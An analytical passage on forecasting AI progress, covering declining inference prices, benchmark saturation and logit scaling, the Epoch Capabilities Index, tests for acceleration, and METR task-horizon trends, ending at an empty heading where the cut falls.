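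The shallowest slope divided by the steepest equals R², here about 0.7, so the gap between the methods widens as the scatter grows. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter price history, the same two methods give declines of 31-fold and about 3,200-fold a year. Ordinary least squares is the right choice for predicting the cost on a known future date, because it estimates the average log cost at each date.

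The WeirdML team ran the models in mid-2025 and used the prices at that time as each model's price at release. This matters little for proprietary models, whose prices rarely change after release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the assigned release prices may be too low. The accuracy levels also share many models, so they are not independent evidence.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset using prices recorded at the time. They collected the cheapest provider's price for each model from Internet Archive copies of price pages by the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified,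 a test of fixing real software bugs.

Their main regression is

log(cost of the benchmark) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t* + error,

where *t* is time in years and logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how the cost changes for models with the same score. If the cost is in natural logarithms, it falls by a factor of e^(−*β*₂) each year. The preferred sample excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

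| Benchmark | Annual decline, preferred sample | 90% interval | Annual decline, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1, which mean a rising cost.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates of decline are so far below Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start later and so miss the fastest early declines, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They also left out price increases, which usually happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. Customers who still needed that model had to pay more, so even these rates may be slightly too fast.

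The regression applies the same rate of decline to every score. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA models into score bands and fitted the cheapest models in each, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Over two years, the cost would fall 960-fold in the highest band and threefold in the lowest, while the pooled rate gives 28-fold. The pooled slope describes neither band, as in the two-product example at the start. The 31-fold rate may be temporary, since the highest band contains the scores that models reached most recently.

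### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A forecaster also needs to know why prices fell, because some causes run out. Sellers can lower prices by cutting their profit margins, but only until those margins are thin. Better hardware and algorithms can keep lowering costs for longer.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate these causes. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They treat the faster decline among models of all kinds as a result of competition. They then divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that hardware of fixed performance gets 30% cheaper each year, and attribute the rest to algorithms. In this scheme,

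total decline = competition × hardware × algorithms.

The factors are roughly 1.15 × 1.43 × 3.2 = 5.3 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 × 1.43 × 3.3 = 11.7 for AIME. Replacing the hardware estimate of 1.43 with Epoch AI's 49% annual growth in performance per dollar would lower the algorithmic factors from 3.2 and 3.3 to about 3.1.

The algorithmic estimate of about threefold a year is similar for both benchmarks, but it depends heavily on selecting only models on the frontier of cost and score. With all open-weight models included, the cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed hardware improvement alone. The algorithmic factor would be 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers have aims other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. That is plausible, but it would mean that the threefold rate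 applies only to frontier models.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared price trends by licence, using token prices mostly from May 2025. They grouped models by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among open-licence models, the lowest price fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. A regression on all open-licence models with middling scores gave a decline of only 3- to 4-fold a year, so the estimate again depended on the method.

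When the researchers added proprietary models to the data, they found that prices at the high end fell much faster, with a sharp drop around May 2024. They attribute most of the 100- to 1,000-fold declines in the wider market to competition and other non-technical causes. This explanation fits the events of that spring and summer. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original input price, the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI followed with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. A price war is closer to a one-time drop in prices than a change in their rate of decline, so extending a line fitted across it amounts to predicting more price wars of the same size.

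### Four prices

Discussions of "the price of AI" often treat four quantities as one:

- The price per token is what a provider charges for a million tokens from a particular model.
- The price at fixed performance is the lowest price, per token or per question, at which any model reaches a given score.
- The cost per completed task includes every token the model uses, as well as the cost of failed attempts.
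- The average price customers pay is total spending divided by the number of tokens sold, after discounts.

Suppose a developer sells model A in the first year. In the second year it replaces A with two models, a reasoning model B and a small model C that performs as well as A. For simplicity, the developer charges only for output tokens.

| | A (year 1) | B (year 2) | C (year 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
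| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 500 | 8,000 | 500 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.005 | $0.032 | $0.0005 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.001 |

The last row divides the cost per attempt by the success rate, which assumes that customers notice failures and that each new attempt has the same chance of success.

Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens. A later model, B, costs $4 per million but uses ten times as many tokens per completed task. Another, C, matches A's performance for $1 per million, so the price of that level of performance has fallen tenfold. If customers buy 80% of their tokens from B and the rest from C, the average price falls to $3.40 per million. But a customer who moves the same tasks from A to B spends four times as much, even though the price per token is 60% lower.

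### Recent data on each price

The posted price of a given model barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. A matched-model index of these prices fell 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Meanwhile, the average price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year, because new models were not cheaper than existing ones.

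Price trends also differ between cheap and expensive models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices have kept falling at the low and middle tiers while flagship prices have held steady or fallen more slowly. In one announcement, OpenAI widened the price gap between its most and least expensive models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1.

Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The trend line for flagships has an R² of 0.03, so Du concludes that exponential decline does not describe flagship prices. But Du defines the tiers partly by price, with economy models below $0.50 per million input tokens and flagships above $5. A model whose price falls below a boundary moves to another tier, which can make the decline within each tier look too slow.

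Du's headline figure of a 600-fold price decline has the opposite problem because it compares GPT-3, the only product of its kind in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a budget model in 2025.

Du also reports a structural break in May 2024, with an *F* statistic of 5.74 and a p-value of 0.005. But Du searched for the date with the highest *F*, and Andrews's 5% threshold for such a search is about 5.9, so the break narrowly misses significance at that level. The test also pools all three tiers, so a growing share of cheap models could produce a break even if no tier's trend had changed.

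Zhu estimates the price at fixed performance with a hedonic index, measuring capability on a scale built from 64 benchmarks. The index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The decline came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

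The 40% figure is sensitive to how Zhu measures capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Dropping those six barely changes the ranking of models, but it lowers the estimated annual declines across three statistical treatments from 40–59% to 29–32%. A price index depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale, and those distances can change even when the ranking does not.

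Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It uses the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

The example usually given for the 13-fold annual decline is far from typical. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026) gives Luna's cost as $0.0004 in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, and the decline as about 725-fold. At the 13-fold annual rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold over 18 months.

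Roodman's and Zhu's results may not conflict. Zhu averages the price per token over all models on sale, while Roodman follows the cheapest way to answer a question. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and even that price per token fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. The remaining gap could come from answers using fewer tokens, from the fast declines of 2023–24 or from Roodman's choice of harder scores. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they cannot settle the question.

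Token prices are a poor guide to the cost per completed task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower token price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the intermediate text of reasoning models accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running them. Token prices can also mislead for models without long reasoning. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose the cheapest adequate model for a request, found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite its lower token price, because it used more tokens.

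Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a benchmark on the top-scoring model grew 3- to 18-fold a year. They also found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. The two findings are compatible because each new record needed a larger model or longer reasoning.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by getting them to use longer outputs, so the gains bring a lasting increase in running costs. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both can be right, because Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest capability, while Epoch AI is describing the cost of an existing one.

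The data are weakest for the average price customers pay. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and many providers charge less for repeated inputs or for work that can wait. Zhu had usage data for just 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025. In that sample, giving more weight to widely used models changed the quality-adjusted price decline from 7-fold a year to about 22-fold. But that index still holds quality constant, so it does not measure the average price customers pay. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the 13-fold figure is not an average price either.

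The table shows what each rate would do to a price of $100 over two years.

| Source | Quantity | Annual decline | Price after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Posted token price of the same model | 7% | $87 |
| Zhu | Token price, adjusted for capability | 40% | $36 |
| Du | Token price of economy models | 47% | $28 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given GPQA score | 5.3-fold | $3.50 |
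| Appenzeller | Lowest token price at a given MMLU score | 10-fold | $1.00 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a given score, five benchmarks | 13-fold | $0.59 |
| WeirdML data | Lowest cost of a given score, least squares | 33-fold | $0.09 |
| Epoch AI | Lowest token price at a given score, median | 50-fold | $0.04 |

### Which price suits which forecast

A company that has built a product on one model and does not plan to switch should forecast its costs from that model's own token price, which will probably stay about the same until the provider withdraws the model.

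The price at fixed performance, counting all the tokens the model uses, is the right measure for predicting when an existing capability will be cheap enough for wide use or misuse. Estimated declines of 5- to 13-fold a year have better support than the 50-fold median, because they come from longer periods or many more models. Even so, they are more appropriate for a capability that only the newest models have than for an old one, whose price may already have stopped falling.

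To predict whether AI will replace paid work, a forecaster needs the cost per completed task at the reliability the employer requires, plus the cost of checking the results. This total can rise without making AI less competitive if the tasks are also getting longer, because paying a person to do a longer task costs more too.

Forecasting AI companies' revenue requires the average price customers pay and the number of tokens they buy. Customers do not keep buying the same level of performance as prices fall, and many spend the savings on better models and longer reasoning. Applying the 13-fold decline to current sales ignores this shift, and so predicts that revenue will collapse unless usage grows 13-fold a year.

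## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it cannot exceed 100%. A straight line fitted to rising scores must eventually pass that limit, whereas prices and computing power can keep changing by a constant percentage for decades.

### The logit scale

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model can answer only the easiest questions, so early improvements barely raise its score. The score climbs fastest once models reach the difficulty of the typical question, then slows when only the hardest questions are left. The logit transformation that Gundlach and colleagues used, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), turns one common version of this curve, the logistic curve, into a straight line. The fraction in brackets is the odds of a correct answer, so adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds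 by about 2.7. If a score starts at 5% and its logit rises by 2 a year, the score reaches about 28% after one year, 74% after two and 96% after three.

| Year | Logit | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −0.9 | 28% | 23 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 74% | 46 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 96% | 21 |

A forecaster who expects each year's gain in percentage points to repeat the next year will predict 51% for year 2, which is far too low, and 120% for year 3. A straight line through the logits predicts both scores correctly.

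Tests often have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a perfect model loses marks wherever the official answer is wrong. With a floor *f* and a ceiling *c*, the transformation becomes ln((*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *s*)). The floor is easy to work out, but the ceiling depends on how many errors the test contains, which its makers may not know until models score well.

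### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group at Berkeley paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems the group had published. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters' central predictions were 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

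On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google published a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva. The forecasters had considered a score that high extremely unlikely. They also underestimated the top score on MMLU, predicting 57% when the best model reached 68%. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on a video benchmark and slower on recognising deliberately distorted images.

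Using logits would not have prevented the error on MATH. The predicted scores already lie close to a straight line in logits, rising by roughly 0.7 a year, but the actual rise was 2.6 in less than 11 months. The forecasters had the right shape but a slope about four times too low. They had little evidence on the slope because every model so far had scored near the bottom of the scale. There was some evidence from earlier benchmarks that scores could rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

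How accurate the forecast looks also depends on when Google happened to make its announcement. The day before, the record was still about 7%, so 12.7% would have been too high. Records move in steps, so a forecast for a particular day can miss badly in either direction even if its average pace is right.

In the following year the record rose to 69.6%, a gain of only 0.8 logits. A forecaster who had extended the pace of the Minerva jump would have predicted about 95%. Steinhardt made his forecast in July 2022 by combining past trends with estimates of how much specific changes would help, such as larger models and more mathematical training data. The actual score of 69.6% fell near the middle of his range.

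Even the 69.6% figure depends on the forecasting questions' rules, which did not allow calculators. GPT-4 reached 84.3% in August 2023 when it could run code.

More recent forecasts have been more accurate. In a survey about progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It began in November 2024 with three tiers, on which leading models scored below 2%. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier of 50 problems in July 2025. Most of the people who wrote them were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed several weeks of research into one problem. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

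The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

| Model | Release | Version of the test | Score | Logit |
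|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | 1 | about 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 1 | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 1 | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 1 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 | 90.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

A straight line through the first five scores rises 54 points a year. It gives 65% for September 2026 and passes 100% in spring 2027. A line through their logits gives 85% for September 2026, which is closer but still too low. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* were at one point even more cautious, with a median just under 70% for the best score by the end of 2026 and a 4% chance that it would reach 90%.

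Part of the jump between March and June 2026 came from a change in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June revision corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been denied credit, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the old version. Recalculating the logits with that ceiling gives a line that predicts 87% for June 2026 and 95% for September, close to the actual scores. This is the largest effect the flaws could have had, since some may not have lowered any model's score. Still, a forecaster who assumed a 100% ceiling in March 2026 was probably fitting the wrong curve.

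The testing conditions also changed before the revision. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the limit on tokens per model tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. It reran only some recent, high-performing models under the new limit. The 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* came from a manual run on the ChatGPT website, after the usual automated setup kept timing out.

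With so few problems, luck matters too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but not the same six. The logit scale magnifies such differences near the top. On the 41 unpublished problems of the revised test, going from 39 correct answers to 40 adds 0.7 to the logit, about as much as seven more correct answers add near the middle. At 41 out of 41 the logit is infinite, so a trend fitted to logits should give little weight to scores near 0% or 100%.

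OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original tier's 48 unpublished problems, which is one possible reason to distrust the rise. The results so far do not suggest that this access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others.

### How benchmarks enter and leave the record

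Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Epoch AI created FrontierMath when models had become too good at older tests such as MATH, and added Tier 4 as they got better at the first three tiers. The latest addition to FrontierMath consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on these problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

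A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI has made little progress in a field. It mostly reflects when the test was made and how hard its makers wanted it to be. It is also a poor starting point for a forecast, because a score near the floor hardly depends on how far the model is from solving the typical problem. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranked Tier 4 among the hardest tests available, but warned that, for this reason, it probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

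Testers also stop running benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models. Suppose researchers publish a new benchmark every year, each follows the path in the first table of this section, and testers drop it after year 3. The average score across the four current benchmarks is then 51% every year, even though scores on each benchmark rise very fast. This composition effect makes the average of whatever benchmarks are in use useless for measuring a trend.

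The average time benchmarks took to saturate has a different bias. It comes out too short because it leaves out benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Researchers may also abandon a test if scores stay near 0% for years, and its slow progress then goes unrecorded.

### Joining benchmarks with item response theory

A longer series needs a common scale for old and new tests. Item response theory provides one by estimating the difficulty of the test items and the ability of the test takers together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies a version of it to whole benchmarks:

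score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_*b* (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)).

Here *C*_*m* is the capability of model *m*, *D*_*b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_*b* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have *α* = 1, and model X scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. X is then 2 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. If a later model, Y, scores 73% on the new benchmark, Y is 1 unit above that benchmark and therefore 2 units above X. The formula also predicts that Y would score 98% on the old benchmark, even if nobody has tested Y on it.

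The paper fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with three or fewer scores. It estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0. It also sets WinoGrande's slope to 1, which fixes the size of the unit.

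On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Models that set a record at release improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula has no term for time, so the steady rise comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the method.

The effect of a year's progress, 0.55 units, on a score depends on the benchmark's slope. It raises a score of 50% to 63% at a slope of 1, and a score of 20% to 80% at a slope of 5. A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so it can saturate quickly even when capability grows at its usual pace.

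Extending the line by three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain roughly three times the size of the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To make this easier to interpret, the paper converts the score into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The conversion formula, fitted to models that have both scores, gives 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be calendar weeks. The same formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock but nearly a year of full-time work.

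That forecast has been close in its first year. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so the forecast rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. A line rising at that rate from GPT-5's score in August 2025 reaches 164 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in.

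### Looking for an acceleration

The trend line of 0.55 units a year probably covers a change in pace. The Rosetta Stone paper also fits a trend with one bend, which it places in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just short of the doubling that the researchers had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration.

They also tested this method on artificial data. It usually detected a real doubling in pace within two or three months when the noise was moderate. But it also reported an acceleration in data that contained none, 38% of the time on average and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Christiano's search for a break in US output ran into the same problem. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, not to confirm them.

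Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses four measures of capability to examine whether a forecaster would have done better with something other than one straight line.

| Measure | Basis | First forecasts use data up to | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon, in logs | Length of tasks, mostly in software | January 2024 | Yes |
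| Combined Math Index | MATH's hardest level, FrontierMath and mathematics competitions | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI built the two narrower indices by applying item response theory to individual questions. For WeirdML, it first rescaled each score to account for lucky guesses and for questions on which no model could get full marks.

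The study fits eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the measure and *t* is time.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two straight segments, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
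| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) |

Curves lower in the table generally imply faster growth. The hyperbola becomes infinite at the date *t*₀. The time horizon is already in logs, so even a single line fitted to it means exponential growth, and the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

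Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the choice of points did not decide the result:

- only models that beat every earlier model when they came out;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day;
- a daily series that draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The last method guards against an error that can arise when developers release models more often in one period. A list of records then has more points from that period, which can look like faster progress or give the period too much weight.

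To compare the curves, Epoch AI used an expanding-window test. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff date, measured the curve's prediction errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors in the six months after each cutoff. Unlike a comparison of fits to past data, this test does not favour a curve just for having more parameters.

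Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best.

Epoch AI also tested these rankings by dropping one model, or one block of days, at a time. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on each measure, so the study is stronger evidence against a single line than for any particular alternative. The choice of alternative matters for longer forecasts, because two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a quadratic or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up.

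The two groups are also not clearly separate. Around late 2024, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing power per answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. These changes came within months of one another, so we cannot tell from the data which mattered most.

Each forecast in the expanding-window test used only earlier data, but the people who chose to split models by reasoning had seen the whole series. No forecaster could have fitted a line to reasoning models before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The test therefore shows that the split was useful once those models existed, but not that anyone could have predicted the change.

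The three measures that accelerated are only partly independent, because they cover many of the same models and FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. They also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

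WeirdML might be an example of this. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that developers have not trained them for. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for a break in the trend could easily have missed a real one.

### How much the split changes the forecast

Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already about 5 points above the line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the old pace.

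Here, using one line or two affects the description of the past more than the forecast for the next few months. A single line through the 18 models that set an overall record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 rises 13.6 points a year, with an R² of 0.94. Extended to January 2027, it reaches 169, while Epoch AI's reasoning line reaches 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. The single line is nearly as steep as the reasoning line because its slope includes the one-time jump in late 2024.

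A forecast that extended the older line would be far too low. It would reach only 147 in January 2027, a score that o3 had already matched in April 2025.

The starting point mattered even more for a forecaster in the summer of 2024. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that no model beat it for almost a year, and then only by a fraction of a point. The five record scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rise by just 2.3 points a year. Extending that trend to August 2025 gives 131, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. The Rosetta Stone paper reports that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have been only slightly too low, probably because its data also include weaker models from before GPT-4. An unusually high first point makes later progress look slow, as AlphaGo Zero does in the compute data.

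### Whether the index has a real unit

All these comparisons of speed assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis, who studied the question as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that it does not. Item response theory orders models fairly well, but the distances between them come from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit of capability each, but no separate measurement confirms that these gains are equal.

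The apparent acceleration depends on the choice of scale. Stretching the part of the ECI scale below about 135 by a factor of 2.3 would make the slopes of the two groups roughly equal without changing any model's rank. Only results from benchmarks that span both parts of the scale could count against the stretched version, and only if scores on those benchmarks follow logistic curves.

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. People with higher IQs tend to do better on many mental tasks, but it makes little sense to ask whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145. He also replaced each model's ECI with its rank among all models and found that the two have a correlation of 0.97 and look much the same on a chart. Nobody would use rank to measure the speed of progress, because a company could make rank rise faster by releasing more intermediate versions.

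His other objection is that some of the acceleration in 2024 could come from a change in what the index measures. Developers and researchers make tests for the skills they are trying to improve, and from 2024 they produced many new ones for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. An index built from those tests gives more weight to the skills that reasoning models were trained for. This explanation fits Lewis's finding that the slopes *α* of benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. It also fits the absence of an acceleration on WeirdML, where the tasks stayed the same.

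This evidence is suggestive at best, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. A real acceleration on reasoning tasks, combined with too little early data on WeirdML, would produce much the same pattern. The best way to separate the two explanations would be to use a broad set of tests that stayed unchanged from 2022 to 2026 and was neither too hard at the start nor too easy at the end. Such sets are rare because benchmarks saturate quickly.

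The index is still useful for predicting benchmark results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability and difficulty estimates account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. A forecast that some model will pass 170 on the ECI is also testable, even if the unit has no deeper meaning. Lewis's objection applies to claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that one model's advance was twice as large as another's.

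Changing the mix of tests can change how models rank. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra had the highest ECI, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses a different combined index, on which Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 5 points below Fable 5.1. A trend line fitted to record-setting models would therefore include Astra if it used the ECI, but not if it used the Artificial Analysis index.

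Neither index directly measures how well a model would do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No known ECI score corresponds to that standard, so forecasting when models will meet it would require repeated results on tasks like these.

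## Task horizons over time: which line fits

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The trend in horizons by release date has become one of the most widely used in AI forecasting. Analysts agree that horizons are rising steeply but disagree about whether the data fit one line or two and whether the trend is straight.

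### The graph of March 2025

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and about 30 hours. They ran 13 leading models on them, from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). For each model they fitted

P(success) = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the logistic function. The model succeeds half the time when *t* = *h*, so *h* is its time horizon.

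Kwa and colleagues then fitted an ordinary trend line to the log of the task horizon, *h*, against release date. The horizon doubled about every seven months, and the fit had an R² of 0.98. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, or 200 times as long. Reaching it takes 7.6 doublings, which at seven months each puts month-long tasks in the second half of 2029. They gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031.

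The original paper also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, the faster estimate was a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. Another check in the original paper gave evidence against a speed-up. Without the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. It was reasonable to mention the speed-up without basing the forecast on it, but the choice greatly affected the forecast date. With a doubling time of four months, month-long tasks arrive in autumn 2027.

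### Doubling times published since

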